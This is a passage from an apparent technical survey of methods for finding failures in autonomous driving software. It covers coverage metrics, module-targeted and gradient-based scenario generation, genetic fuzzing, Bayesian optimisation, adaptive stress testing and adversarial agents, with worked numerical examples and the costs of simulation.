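Kim and colleagues' tests of Apollo's planner called 83.63 per cent of the functions and reached 63.22 per cent of the decision outcomes. These figures leave out code that can't run, code that needs different settings and situations outside the scope of the study, so the share of the whole planner was lower. The coverage data also showed that the tests never reached one stage of right turns at traffic lights. Apollo is supposed to stop, creep forward and then cross, but after it stopped, the car always exceeded the speed at which the planner skips the creeping stage. The turn might have looked normal to a tester who could see only how the car moved.

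Code can have high coverage and still be wrong. For example, a planner might brake if the gap is under 15 m. Tests with gaps of 5 m and 50 m cover both outcomes of that decision, but neither shows that the car needs 17.4 m on a wet road.

Code coverage is of little use for testing neural networks because a network performs much the same calculations on every image, so a single image can execute nearly all the code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. The method gives the same image to several networks trained for the same task, then alters the image to activate new neurons and make the networks disagree. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong, so the method doesn't need a person to label the image.

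*DeepTest* (Tian, Pei and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to driving by adding rain, fog, blur and other changes to road images. It kept the combinations that increased neuron coverage. The correct steering angle should stay roughly the same in the rain, so the method counted a large change in the network's output as an error. Both papers reported thousands of errors.

The errors alone don't show that neuron coverage was a good guide, since altering images at random also produces errors. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues found that aiming for higher neuron coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural images. One likely reason is that a neuron, unlike a branch in the code, rarely corresponds to a single rule. The same neuron may respond to a shadow and to a tyre, and the network's decision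 depends on combinations of thousands of neurons. A few varied images may activate every neuron while producing only a tiny fraction of those combinations.

### Aiming tests at one module

In a modular system, a tester can use the structure of one module to decide which situations to create. Apollo's planner sorts each moment of a drive into one of 14 types of scene, such as following a lane or approaching a stop sign. Kim and colleagues went through the code by hand and listed 80 ways one scene can continue or lead to another. They tested 30 of these and could not test the rest, mostly because the simulator's maps lacked the necessary information.

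They then added one other car to each situation, with eight possible starting positions around the ego vehicle and nine possible manoeuvres, and kept the 32 combinations that might get in the ego vehicle's way. This gave 712 starting scenarios, which a genetic algorithm turned into 20,635 tests by varying the other car's position, movement and speed. The code determined where the search started, but the score that guided each step used only visible behaviour, such as the distance between the cars and how far the ego vehicle strayed from the lane centre.

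The tests produced 520 hazardous runs, which Kim and colleagues traced to 15 causes, 14 of them previously unknown. In at least 407 of these runs, the car got stuck or failed to complete its task instead of crashing, so an oracle that checked only for collisions would have passed them.

In a nine-hour comparison, the full method found 10 distinct faults, a version that kept the genetic algorithm but chose its starting scenarios at random found 7, and random testing found 4. Choosing the starting scenarios systematically therefore uncovered about three more faults, though some of that gain may come from the list of manoeuvres, which was taken from ISO 34502 and not from the code. Kim and colleagues compared their method only with reduced versions of itself, so the experiment doesn't show how it compares with other tools. The code analysis is also specific to Apollo. Testers would have to repeat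 it for another planner, and at least check it whenever Baidu reorganises Apollo's.

In *MoDitector*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use a grey-box method that needs each module's outputs but not its code. They criticise black-box searches for not showing which module caused a crash and for tending to find the failures of the weakest module.

To check this, they ran two existing searches for six hours each on Pylot, an open-source driving system with separate modules. One of them, BehAVExplor, found 265 failures, but in 190 of them no single module was clearly the cause. Of the other 75, the prediction module caused 57, control caused 3 and perception caused 6, which would have given a developer responsible for perception few failures to study.

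Testing each module separately would not solve the problem, because many module errors do not cause the drive to fail. Wang and colleagues started with 100 failure-free drives and added moderate errors to the output of one module at a time, such as shifting the predicted paths of other cars by up to half a metre. On average, only 6 per cent of the drives failed when the errors were in perception, 17 per cent when they were in prediction and 15 per cent when they were in planning.

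Their own method searches for crashes in which only the chosen module makes an error. It evaluates each module against the input that module received, so that errors passed on from another module don't count against it. Suppose a car is 20 m ahead but perception places it at 22 m. The method then compares the predicted path with that car's true path shifted by the same 2 m. It attributes an error to the planner only if the planned path runs into objects at the positions given by perception and prediction, and to the control module if the autonomous vehicle strays from the planned path.

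The search tries to raise the following score:

score = (error of the chosen module − average error of the other modules) − smallest distance to another object

The score adds up the errors over the last half-second of the run. A high score means the chosen module did badly, the others did well and the car came close to a crash.

Wang and colleagues report that their method found an average of 216.7 crashes traceable to one module, compared with 79 for the better of the two black-box searches and about 70 for random testing. This comparison favors the new method, because the others were not looking for that kind of crash. Removing the module errors from the method's own score gives a fairer estimate. For the prediction module, this reduced the number of crashes from 75.3 to 33, so reading the messages between modules more than doubled the number of crashes found. It also added very little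 computing time, since calculating the score took 0.11 seconds per scenario, while the simulation took almost three minutes.

### Using gradients to make a scenario worse

A tester who knows the equations for how cars move can calculate which change would make a scenario more dangerous. If the car in front brakes at a m/s² for four seconds, it ends up ½ × a × 4² = 8a metres further back than if it had held its speed. The derivative of the gap with respect to a is −8, so each extra 1 m/s² of braking shortens the gap by 8 m. A gradient is a list of such derivatives, one for each number the tester can vary.

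The 8 m figure would be right only if the ego vehicle didn't react. To include its reaction, the tester also has to differentiate through the driving software, calculating how the front car's new position changes the image, how the image changes the network's output and how that output changes the ego vehicle's movement. This requires the network's weights and a simulator whose image-drawing step has usable derivatives.

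*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) tested scenario generation both with and without access to the system's internals. Each scenario lasts 20 seconds, divided into 80 steps, and each car other than the ego vehicle has a steering value and an acceleration value at every step. With four other cars, that makes 640 numbers to adjust. KING runs the scenario with the real driving software and calculates a score that is low if another car comes close to the ego vehicle, adding penalties if the other cars hit each other or leave the road. It then uses the score's gradient to adjust all 640 numbers at once and runs the scenario again, repeating this until a collision occurs or time runs out.

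The main experiment had 240 scenarios, with three minutes of computing for each:

| Method | Scenarios with a collision | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Best search without gradients | 68.3% | 1.40 s |
| Gradients through the motion model only | 82.5% | 1.90 s |
| Gradients through the motion model and the driving software | 75.8% | 3.27 s |

Hanselmann and colleagues describe KING's success rate as 20 per cent higher than that of gradient-free search, which is a difference of about 14 percentage points. KING's advantage in speed was smaller. It took 7.8 seconds on average to cause collisions in half the scenarios, compared with 8.2 for the best gradient-free search. KING was slightly slower with one other car but about a third faster with four, probably because gradients help more when there are more numbers to adjust.

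The best-performing version of KING treats the driving software as a black box and relies on the simulator's model of how cars move. Adding gradients through the software made the method perform worse, because each attempt took much longer and fewer fit in the available time. This result may not hold for every system, since Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that gradients through the software matter more when the software is harder to defeat.

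Because gradients from the motion model were enough, KING could also attack TransFuser, a driving network that receives camera and lidar data from a simulator that can't provide gradients. KING caused collisions in at least 80 per cent of the scenarios with four other cars.

The collisions also helped improve the software. The network in the main experiment crashed on 17.5 per cent of a set of hand-written intersection routes. After further training on a mixture of KING's scenarios and normal traffic, its crash rate fell to 8.1 per cent. Further training on normal traffic alone did not help.

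### From a failure to its cause

The most practical benefit of access may be that it helps developers locate a fault so they can repair it. In the failed lane change, Apollo's rule adds half the width of each lane and a buffer of 0.3 m. For two lanes of 3.5 m, this gives 1.75 + 1.75 + 0.3 = 3.8 m, which is less than the measured 3.88 m. After a patch, the car changed lanes in time.

Another fault that Kim and colleagues found would be even harder to understand from the outside. Apollo stops at a stop sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of the car, and only the part of the planner that handles stop signs can remove it. In one test, the car failed to change lanes before the sign and calculated a new route when its front had already crossed the stop line. The planner therefore classified the situation as ordinary lane following, so nothing removed the wall and the car stayed there permanently.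 An observer might have concluded that the car was too cautious, or that its camera had detected something on the road.

Kim and colleagues patched 4 of the 15 faults and saw no side effects in later tests. The others were harder to repair, even though their causes were known, because they required changes to the algorithms that calculate the car's path, or functions that Apollo lacked.

It can also be unclear which module is to blame. In one crash, Apollo did not reliably detect a stationary car until it was 20 m away. At full braking, it could have stopped in about 6.5 m, but the planner, which is also designed to keep the ride comfortable, did not brake hard enough. Kim and colleagues classify this as a planning fault, but earlier detection might also have prevented the crash.

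Wang and colleagues checked their diagnoses by rerunning the crashes and replacing the blamed module's output with a correct one. This prevented about 89 per cent of the crashes blamed on perception or prediction, and all of those blamed on planning or control. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks because, with no single correct plan to substitute, they used immediate braking, which would probably prevent many crashes whichever module had caused them.

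The method also examines only the last half-second before a crash. If perception misses a car for three seconds and detects it just before impact, the method may attribute the crash to the planner, even though the planner could no longer prevent it. The method also gives no diagnosis when several modules make mistakes, which was the most common case among the failures BehAVExplor found.

### Who can use these methods

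A manufacturer can use all of the methods above on its own software. Outside assessors, such as regulators, test laboratories and independent researchers, usually receive only a finished car or a program whose code they cannot see. They can run it in any situation they like, but most of these methods also require access to its internals.

| Method | What the tester needs | Possible with a sealed system? |
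|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | A mathematical model or the network's weights | No |
| Code coverage | The code, or a version that records which parts ran | No |
| Neuron coverage | Values inside the network | No |
| Tests aimed at a module, using its code | The module's code | No |
| Tests aimed at a module, using its outputs | Each module's outputs during a run | Only if the maker provides them |
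| Gradients through the motion model | The equations of motion and many runs | Yes |
| Gradients through the driving software | The network's weights | No |

Researchers who lack access to a system's internals often use open-source systems such as Apollo and Pylot instead, but their results may not apply to the closed systems that companies put on the road.

A manufacturer could compromise by giving an assessor the outputs of each module but not the code. The assessor could then check whether the perception module had detected the pedestrian before a crash, without learning how the module works. But she would have to trust that the outputs were complete, and she would need enough documentation to interpret them.

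Full access helps less with an end-to-end network because it has no list of scenes to extract and no hand-written conditions to read. A tester can use the weights to calculate gradients, but in the KING experiment, calculating gradients through the driving software took more time than it saved. The weights also allow formal verification, which is still limited to much narrower questions than whether the car drives safely. Wang and colleagues left end-to-end systems out of their study because their method depends on separate modules.

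If an end-to-end network has a recognisable object-detection stage, a tester could compare the detected objects with the true ones, much as in a modular system. However, later stages may also receive information that isn't in the list of detected objects. The network might brake for a pedestrian who is missing from the list, or hit one who is on it, so the list is a less reliable guide to the cause of a crash than the messages between separate modules.

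## How does a black-box search find a failure?

A black-box search runs the driving software in a simulator many times and uses the results so far to decide what the other cars should do in the next run.

### Three things to search for

As before, **x** is a sequence of disturbances, f is the simulator with the driving software inside it, and ψ is a safety property. Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks.

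For falsification, one crash is enough, however odd the traffic that led to it.

Most-likely-failure analysis also needs a model of how often each disturbance occurs. Engineers can build this model, p(**x**), from expert knowledge or recorded traffic. The task is then to find

the **x** with the highest p(**x**) among those for which f(**x**) violates ψ

Failure probability estimation asks how often the car would fail if the disturbances occurred as often as the model predicts:

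P = probability that f(**x**) violates ψ when **x** follows p

For example, a car might crash when another driver cuts in 12 m ahead with a speed difference of 8 m/s, and also when the gap is 10 m and the speed difference is 15 m/s. Finding either crash is enough for falsification. A search for the most likely failure should return whichever crash happens more often in real traffic, and an estimate of the failure probability has to account for both crashes and all others.

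### Measuring how close a run came to failure

Pass/fail results alone give a search little guidance. If the first 50 runs all pass, the results don't show which runs nearly ended in a crash. The tester therefore needs a cost function, which assigns each run a number that gets lower as the run gets more dangerous. Corso and colleagues require this number to fall below a fixed threshold exactly when the run violates the safety property.

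A common measure for collisions is the miss distance, the smallest distance between the two vehicles during the run. It is easy to calculate but does not account for speed, so a 2 m gap gets the same score in a traffic jam, where it is normal, as it does at motorway speed, where it is dangerous.

For more complicated properties, testers can write a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents*, used this property to test a cruise controller:

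□[0, T] (d ≥ d_safe)

The box means "always", so the formula reads, "At every moment from the start until time T, the distance d is at least the safe distance." Here d is the distance between the front bumpers of the two cars, and the safe distance is 4.7 m, which is one car length (4.54 m) plus a small margin.

The robustness of such a formula is the margin by which a run satisfies or violates it. For this formula, it is the smallest value of d − 4.7 during the run. If the closest distance between the cars is 5.2 m, the robustness is 0.5 m. If the closest distance is 4.5 m, the robustness is −0.2 m, and the negative sign means that the run violated the property.

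Another formula in the survey by Corso and colleagues requires a vehicle to come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. The vehicle only has to get that close once, so the robustness is the largest value of 10 − (distance to the goal) over that time. A search using this formula could find drives like those in which Apollo got stuck. The formula needs a time limit because a simulation that ends after ten minutes can't show that the car would never have arrived.

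Robustness can mislead a search when a formula combines quantities of different sizes. Suppose a car must keep a gap of at least 5 m and also stay within 1 m of the lane centre. The robustness of an "and" is the smaller of the two margins. The lane margin never exceeds 1 m, so the gap has no effect on robustness until it shrinks below 6 m, and reducing it from 50 m to 10 m changes nothing. Rescaling helps, but Corso and colleagues point out that the tester may not know the range of each quantity in advance.

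### A search in four runs

In the cut-in scenario, the gap ranges from 10 to 60 m and the speed difference from 0 to 15 m/s. Suppose the ego vehicle takes r = 1 second to react and then brakes at b = 6 m/s². If Δv is the speed difference, the distance left between the cars once their speeds match is

margin = gap − r·Δv − Δv²/(2b)

The car crashes if this margin reaches zero. The search has no access to the formula and receives only the margin at the end of each run.

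With a gap of 30 m and a speed difference of 5 m/s, the margin is 30 − 5 − 25/12 = 22.9 m. With a gap of 12 m and a speed difference of 8 m/s, the margin is 12 − 8 − 64/12 = −1.3 m, so the car crashes. The EU rule requires a car to avoid this collision if the gap is at least 7.3 m, so the crash counts as a failure.

A very simple search starts with the safe scenario, changes both numbers at random by up to 10 m and 2 m/s, and keeps the change if the margin gets smaller. It might go like this:

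| Run | Gap | Speed difference | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 m | 5 m/s | 22.9 m | Starting point |
| 2 | 35 m | 6 m/s | 26.0 m | Worse, so go back to run 1 |
| 3 | 22 m | 7 m/s | 10.9 m | Better, so continue from here |
| 4 | 12 m | 8 m/s | −1.3 m | Crash |

This problem doesn't need a search, though. About 12 per cent of combinations of gap and speed difference lead to a crash, so a tester who picks them at random will need about eight runs on average to find a crash. At 30 seconds per run, that takes about four minutes.

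A search becomes useful when failures are rare. Suppose a crash requires five parameters all to be in the worst tenth of their ranges. Only one random run in 100,000 will produce it, and 100,000 runs take 35 days on one simulator. If the value the search minimizes falls a little each time one more parameter reaches its worst tenth, the search can find them one at a time, in about ten tries each. That takes about 50 runs, or 25 minutes. The search is no faster than random testing if the value stays the same until all five are right, because it can't detect partial progress.

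The cost may also lead the search into a dead end. A smaller gap might make the ego vehicle brake earlier, for example, so that every small change from a near miss makes the scenario safer, even though a very different scenario would cause a crash. A search that accepts only improvements stops there. Simulated annealing, one of the methods Corso and colleagues review, sometimes accepts a worse scenario, with probability

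exp(−β × increase in cost)

where β controls how strict the search is. With β = 0.5 per metre, it would accept run 2 in the table, which was 3.1 m worse than run 1, about one time in five.

### Genetic search and fuzzing

Fuzzing is a software testing technique in which a tool feeds a program many altered inputs until something goes wrong. *AV-FUZZER* applied it to driving in 2020, using a genetic algorithm to decide which inputs to alter. It tested all of Apollo 3.5, including the software that processes camera and lidar data.

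The tool leaves the road unchanged and varies what the other cars do. A scenario is a list of manoeuvres for each car, such as changing lanes or accelerating to a target speed between 0 and 41 m/s. The cost function, called the safety potential, is

δ = d_safe − d_stop

where d_safe is how far the ego vehicle can travel before it hits something, and d_stop is the distance it needs to stop with comfortable braking. Unlike the miss distance, δ takes speed into account. The tool calculates it four times per second and uses the lowest value from the run.

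Scenarios with a low δ are more likely to enter the next generation, but a few safer ones also survive because parts of them may be useful. The algorithm then swaps cars between pairs of scenarios with a probability of 0.4 and replaces single manoeuvres with a probability of 0.3.

Two additions make the search faster and its results more varied. When a scenario comes close to a crash, the tool pauses the main search and tries variants of that scenario for five generations, at twice the usual mutation rate. When the scores stop improving, the tool restarts the search with new scenarios. To choose them, it generates 1,000 random candidates and keeps those in which the other cars' paths differ most from all the paths it has already tried. Comparing paths requires no simulation, so this step takes little time.

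The researchers gave each method ten hours on a freeway and ten hours on an urban road. *AV-FUZZER* found 13 crashes that were Apollo's fault, a version of adaptive stress testing found 5, and random testing found 1. Each run took 3.6 minutes, so the 20 hours allowed only about 330 runs. The first crash on the freeway came after almost three hours, or about 49 runs.

The 13 crashes fell into five types. In one, two cars were driving side by side and Apollo perceived them as a single vehicle in the next lane. Few engineers would have thought to write a test for that. In another, a car ahead of Apollo hit a stationary vehicle and stopped abruptly. Apollo began to brake 7.3 m away at 41 km/h, but it needed at least 8.75 m to stop. In a third, a slow car cut in from the next lane, and Apollo often mistook it for a stationary one. A thorough set of hand-written cut-in scenarios might well have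 found this type.

The researchers then ran the search for another 180 hours and found 46 more crashes, all of the same five types. This suggests the tool had found most of what it could with these manoeuvres on these two roads, but other roads or pedestrians might have revealed more. In the full 200 hours, adaptive stress testing found two of the types and random testing found one. The paper gives a single count for each method and road, so chance may explain part of the difference in the first 20 hours.

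Genetic search has remained popular. *CORTEX-AVD* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) used it on six types of intersection conflict in CARLA, with a cost function that gives more points to more dangerous runs. A collision scores 10 points. Up to 12 more depend on the distance between the cars, their distance when they were approaching fastest, and the time to collision at that moment, so two runs without a collision can have very different scores.

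The search caused 3,249 collisions in 18,000 runs (18.1 per cent), compared with 2,482 in 18,000 random runs (13.8 per cent). The gain is modest partly because random testing already worked well and partly because the search needed time to improve. In the last 10 of its 30 generations, about 23 per cent of its runs ended in a collision, compared with 13 per cent of the random ones. The algorithm could also vary the ego vehicle's speed and braking, so some of the collisions may reflect a badly adjusted car more than difficult traffic.

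A search can look for broken rules instead of crashes. In *Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2024) compare pairs of runs. One run might take place on a clear day and the other in fog, with everything else the same, and the rule might be that the car should slow down when visibility drops. The search scores each pair by how badly it breaks the rule, so the tester doesn't have to know the correct speed in either case. The algorithm evolves the scenarios together with the changes it applies to them. Yousefizadeh and colleagues tested a driving system called InterFuser in CARLA and report that their search found more severe and more varied violations than the methods they compared it with. Experts judged that most of these violations were real safety risks.

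*AV-FUZZER* is still a standard point of comparison. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) tests Apollo with a search that looks first for conflicts between vehicles and then for collisions, and compares it with three competing methods, including AV-FUZZER. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) credits AV-FUZZER with showing that guided mutation works, and DriveFuzz, a later tool, with adding driving quality to the feedback. The same paper criticises such tools for running a single loop of generating and evaluating scenarios, which makes it hard for one testing strategy to use evidence from another.

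A genetic algorithm needs only one number from the simulator at the end of each run. When that number is δ, however, calculating it requires the positions and speeds of all the cars.

### Predicting which run to try next

A genetic algorithm passes on the better scenarios and makes little use of the rest. Bayesian optimisation uses all of them to build a statistical model of the cost function, often a Gaussian process. For any untested scenario, the model predicts the cost with a range of uncertainty, which is wider for scenarios unlike those already tested. The algorithm uses these predictions to choose a scenario, runs it, updates the model with the result and repeats.

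Suppose the model predicts a margin of 5 m, give or take 1 m, for one cut-in, and 8 m, give or take 10 m, for another. One common rule picks the second, even though its predicted margin is larger on average, because that margin could be as low as −2 m, which would be a crash. The first cut-in's margin is unlikely to be less than 4 m. If the second cut-in's margin turns out to be 15 m, the model then predicts safer outcomes for similar scenarios, and the algorithm may try the first cut-in next.

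This calculation is worthwhile when each simulation is slow or expensive. The model treats each result as a noisy measurement, so the search also works with a simulator whose results vary slightly between runs of the same scenario. Like genetic search, Bayesian optimisation needs only a score from each run.

However, Corso and colleagues note that Gaussian processes scale poorly to many parameters or many runs. In the standard method, computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs, so going from 100 to 1,000 runs multiplies it by 1,000. One remedy is to use a rough model of the whole space to pick promising regions and a separate, more detailed model inside each region. Bayesian optimisation seems better suited to a cut-in with five parameters than to a minute of traffic in which several cars may change their behaviour every second. *AV-FUZZER* gives similar reasons for using a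 genetic algorithm instead.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) looks for the most likely failure. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) describes its use on a prototype system that warns pilots of collisions, where it searched for the most likely ways for two aircraft to come dangerously close. He argues that developers can't eliminate every failure in an environment as unpredictable as road traffic, so they need to know which ones are most likely.

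AST doesn't choose a whole scenario at once. At each step, the algorithm picks a disturbance, the simulator moves forward and the algorithm receives a reward:

- 0 if the system has failed
- a large penalty if the time has run out without a failure
- log p(x_t | s_t), the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance in the current situation, at every other step

The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, and more negative for less likely events. Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so the total reward for a sequence that ends in failure is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. The algorithm therefore gets the highest reward by finding the most likely sequence that ends in failure.

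Suppose the driver ahead has a 1 per cent chance of braking hard at each of five steps and otherwise drives normally. A crash that requires one hard braking has a total reward of ln 0.01 + 4 × ln 0.99 = −4.65. A crash that requires three has a total of about −13.8, so the algorithm ranks the first higher. If the driver never brakes hard, the total is −0.05, which would rank highest if there were no penalty of 100 for ending without a crash. With the penalty, it ranks lowest.

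One way to choose the disturbances is Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used by programs that play board games. The algorithm builds a tree of the disturbance sequences it has tried. It follows branches that have earned high rewards, while still trying some it has hardly explored, and adds a new disturbance at the end. It then completes the run with random disturbances and uses the total reward to update the value of every branch it followed.

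The search can also use deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from many runs which disturbance to choose in each situation. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which extended AST from aircraft to cars, reports that this approach found likelier failures than tree search, and did so more efficiently.

But the network needed the simulation's internal state as input, and the tester had to retrain it for every starting situation. In *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019) addressed both problems with a network that has a memory. It receives the starting situation and its own previous disturbance, and uses its memory to keep track of the rest. The simulator then only has to start a run, move forward step by step and return the reward. They tested the method on a car approaching a pedestrian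 crossing the road.

Even when AST works as intended, it tends to return failures that no driver could have avoided and to find the same kind of failure repeatedly. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported both problems in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* and reduced them by adding knowledge about driving to the reward.

Researchers also disagree about how well AST copes with realistic simulations. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) says that AST can find failures "without reducing scenario complexity". *AV-FUZZER* blames this kind of complexity for AST's poor result in its experiment. It argues that reinforcement learning works best when the algorithm meets similar situations many times, but that cars in a detailed simulation are almost never in the same positions at the same speeds twice. This explanation is plausible, but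 the researchers didn't test it separately. Their tool also differed from AST in using restarts and a local search around near misses, and in looking for as many different crashes as possible rather than the most likely one.

### Training another driver to cause crashes

A genetic algorithm produces a fixed list of actions, such as "change lanes after three seconds, then brake". The same actions may cause no trouble if the ego vehicle starts 10 m further back. An adversarial agent, by contrast, is a simulated driver or pedestrian trained through reinforcement learning to observe the situation and react in ways that make the ego vehicle fail. The car in front in the experiment by Kuutti and colleagues was an adversarial agent.

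Without limits, the agent would learn to ram the ego vehicle, and we would learn nothing about the quality of the driving software. Qin and colleagues therefore give the agent rules, also written in temporal logic and ranked by priority. The agent gets no reward until the run ends. If it has kept all the rules, its reward depends on the robustness of the ego vehicle's safety property, with more serious violations giving larger rewards. If it has broken a rule, it gets a penalty that grows with the rule's importance, and obeying less important rules can't offset that penalty.

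In a cruise control test in CARLA, the agent drove the car in front and chose among three levels of acceleration at each step. After an average of 1.9 hours of training, it succeeded in about 55 per cent of runs. In another test, the agent merged into the ego vehicle's lane. It had to be in front of the ego vehicle when it merged, because otherwise it could always have caused a crash by driving into the ego vehicle's side. Its success rate was 71 per cent after 2.5 hours of training, but only 76 per cent after 9.4 hours. Both controllers under test followed a few simple formulas, so these training times may be a poor guide to testing a system like Apollo.

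The main advantage Qin and colleagues claim for a trained agent is that testers can reuse it after the driving software changes, whereas a fixed sequence requires a new search. They tested this mainly in a simple game where an agent chases the ego on a 4 × 4 grid. The agent caught the ego from 68 per cent of starting positions, compared with about 10 per cent for agents that moved at random. When the ego moved faster or slower than in training, the rate stayed between 68 and 73 per cent. On a 10 × 10 grid, it dropped to 9 per cent, although random agents caught the ego from only 0.3 per cent of positions. If this carries over to driving, an old agent may still be useful against a slightly altered controller, but testers would probably have to train a new one for a very different road.

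Agents can also learn from camera images. Sharif and Marijan trained one to disrupt two other cars at a junction, each controlled by its own neural network. The agent had no access to the networks' weights or to the images they received. It learned to steer off the road while crossing the junction, an unusual sight that could cause the other cars to make mistakes. The researchers then continued training the two networks with the agent present, which made the cars collide and leave the road less often.

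Training an agent requires a simulator that can start new runs and advance one step at a time. After each step, the simulator has to show the agent what is happening, either as a few numbers, such as distances and speeds, or as an image.

### What the simulator has to provide

Some methods also need to restart the simulation from a situation it has already reached. A rapidly exploring random tree, originally a method for planning robot movements, stores these situations as a tree. It picks a random target situation, such as two cars 5 m apart at 20 m/s, and finds the stored situation closest to it. From there, it tries a disturbance that should bring the simulation closer to the target, and adds the result to the tree. This spreads the search across many different situations, and a new run can continue from partway through an old one without repeating the earlier steps.

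The method has to know the full state of the simulated traffic and be able to return to an earlier one. This can be difficult with a complete driving system because, partway through a drive, the software has already identified nearby objects and planned a path. The simulator would have to restore the software's memory as well as the positions of the cars. The alternative is to replay the run from the beginning, which works only if the same disturbances always lead to the same result.

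| Method | What the algorithm chooses | What it needs from the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic search, simulated annealing | A whole scenario | One score per run |
| Bayesian optimisation | A whole scenario | One score per run |
| AST, in Koren and Kochenderfer's version | One disturbance at a time | Step, reset and a reward |
| Adversarial agent | A reaction to each situation | Step, reset and the traffic state or an image |
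| Rapidly exploring random tree | A disturbance from a stored situation | The full state and a way to return to it |

A tester can use genetic search or Bayesian optimisation even when the system is sealed and the simulator reports only a final score. The drawback of needing so little information, according to Corso and colleagues, is that these methods have to choose the entire sequence of disturbances at once, which gets much harder as the run gets longer.

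### What makes the search cheaper for engineers

Engineers do most of their work at the start, when they connect the driving software to the simulator, decide what the search may vary and within what limits, and write the cost function. After that, each extra run takes almost none of their time. Shimanuki and colleagues got 18,000 search runs from six types of intersection scenario.

The size of the driving software also matters much less than in formal verification. The number of runs a search needs depends on how many things it can vary, how rare the failures are and how well the cost function guides it towards them. A larger system may take longer to simulate, but the same algorithm can test the whole of Apollo or a cruise controller that consists of one formula. A company that replaces its modular system with an end-to-end network can keep the same search, provided the new system connects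 to the simulator and the cost function depends only on how the car moves.

Many of the runs can also be done in parallel. For each intersection scenario, Shimanuki and colleagues' genetic search used 30 generations of 100 runs, averaging 13.5 seconds each. These 3,000 runs would take more than 11 hours one after another, but about seven minutes on 100 simulators, because the runs within a generation don't depend on each other. More than 100 simulators wouldn't help, since each generation depends on the results of the one before. Basic Bayesian optimisation is harder to run in parallel because it updates its model after every run, while random testing can use any number of simulators.

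Developers can also repeat the search for every new release. *AV-FUZZER* found all five types of crash in 20 hours, which would fit easily between Apollo's weekly updates, even on a single computer. Lee describes a variant of AST that looks for failures that occur in one of two systems but not the other. A developer could use it to look for situations that the old version handled safely and the new one doesn't.

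This kind of search needs a simulator in which the tester can change the traffic freely, and some companies don't have one. In *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review carried out with people from industry, practitioners assessed AutoFuzz, which combines evolutionary search with a neural network that predicts which scenarios will lead to new traffic violations. They found it promising but couldn't yet use it on a large scale. Many of their scenarios were recordings of real drives, and their software didn't let them freely change what the other cars in a recording did.

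## What makes black-box search expensive?

Some searches need thousands of simulator runs to find their first failure, and each run takes computing time.

### How fast the possibilities multiply

Suppose eight cars surround the ego vehicle on a motorway. At each step, every one of them can hold its course, brake, accelerate, move left or move right. Together they have 5⁸ = 390,625 joint choices per step, and over ten steps about 8 × 10⁵⁵ possible sequences. In general, n cars with k actions each have

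kⁿᵀ

possible sequences over T steps. Because n and T are both in the exponent, a ninth car multiplies the ten-step total by almost ten million, and an eleventh step multiplies it by 390,625. Shorter steps have the same effect as a longer run. Five seconds of traffic takes 10 steps of half a second or 50 steps of a tenth of a second, and with 50 steps the total has 280 digits.

These totals don't determine how many runs a search needs, because many sequences may lead to a crash. If a crash only requires one particular car to take a particular action at each of three particular steps, then 1 random sequence in 125 causes it, whatever the other seven cars do. If it requires two cars to each take a particular action at each of five steps, only 1 in 9.8 million does. At 30 seconds per run, random testing would find the first kind of crash within an hour or two, but would need about nine years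 to find the second.

Methods that choose a whole sequence at once, such as genetic algorithms, must set 80 actions in the ten-step example and 800 in a 100-step run. Early actions also change the effect of later ones. If a car brakes at step 2, the ego vehicle may drop back far enough that a lane change at step 9 no longer causes a crash. A single score at the end of the run doesn't show which of the 80 actions mattered.

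Reinforcement learning eases this problem because its rule for choosing the next action doesn't have to grow with the length of the run. If the algorithm learns that cutting in at a gap of 12 m tends to cause trouble, it can apply that at step 9 or step 900.

However, the algorithm has to learn the rule by trial and error. Corso and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may need many samples and that its training is complex and sometimes brittle. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, used reinforcement learning to make a car hit a pedestrian at a crossing. The scenario had only one car and one pedestrian, but in one version of the test, with runs of 50 steps, the algorithm needed 44,800 steps, or about 900 full runs, to find its first collision.

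### What a run costs

Practitioners also care about computing time. Lou and colleagues interviewed developers and identified faster testing as one of their four common needs.

The time per run ranges from seconds to many minutes. Scenarios in the simulator CARLA took about 13 minutes each on average in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). The Apollo tests in *AV-FUZZER* took 3.6 minutes each, and the intersection tests by Shimanuki and colleagues took 13.5 seconds. These times can't be used to rank the simulators, because the scenarios, driving software and computers all differed. In 24 hours, one simulator can complete about 110 runs of 13 minutes, 400 runs of 3.6 minutes or 6,400 runs of 13.5 seconds. At 13 minutes per run, 900 runs take eight days, and the 100,000 runs that Kuutti and colleagues used would take two and a half years.

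A photorealistic simulator is slow partly because it has to compute what every camera and lidar would pick up at each moment. The driving software then has to interpret that data. A simplified simulator can skip both steps and give the planner the positions and speeds of the other cars directly, or a plain picture of the traffic from above. Hanselmann and colleagues' gradient-free search used such a picture and took 1.4 seconds for a 20-second scenario, about 14 times faster than real time. By contrast, Koren and colleagues' experiment in DriveSim, a detailed simulator from NVIDIA, took ten hours for 4,060 steps, or about nine seconds per step.

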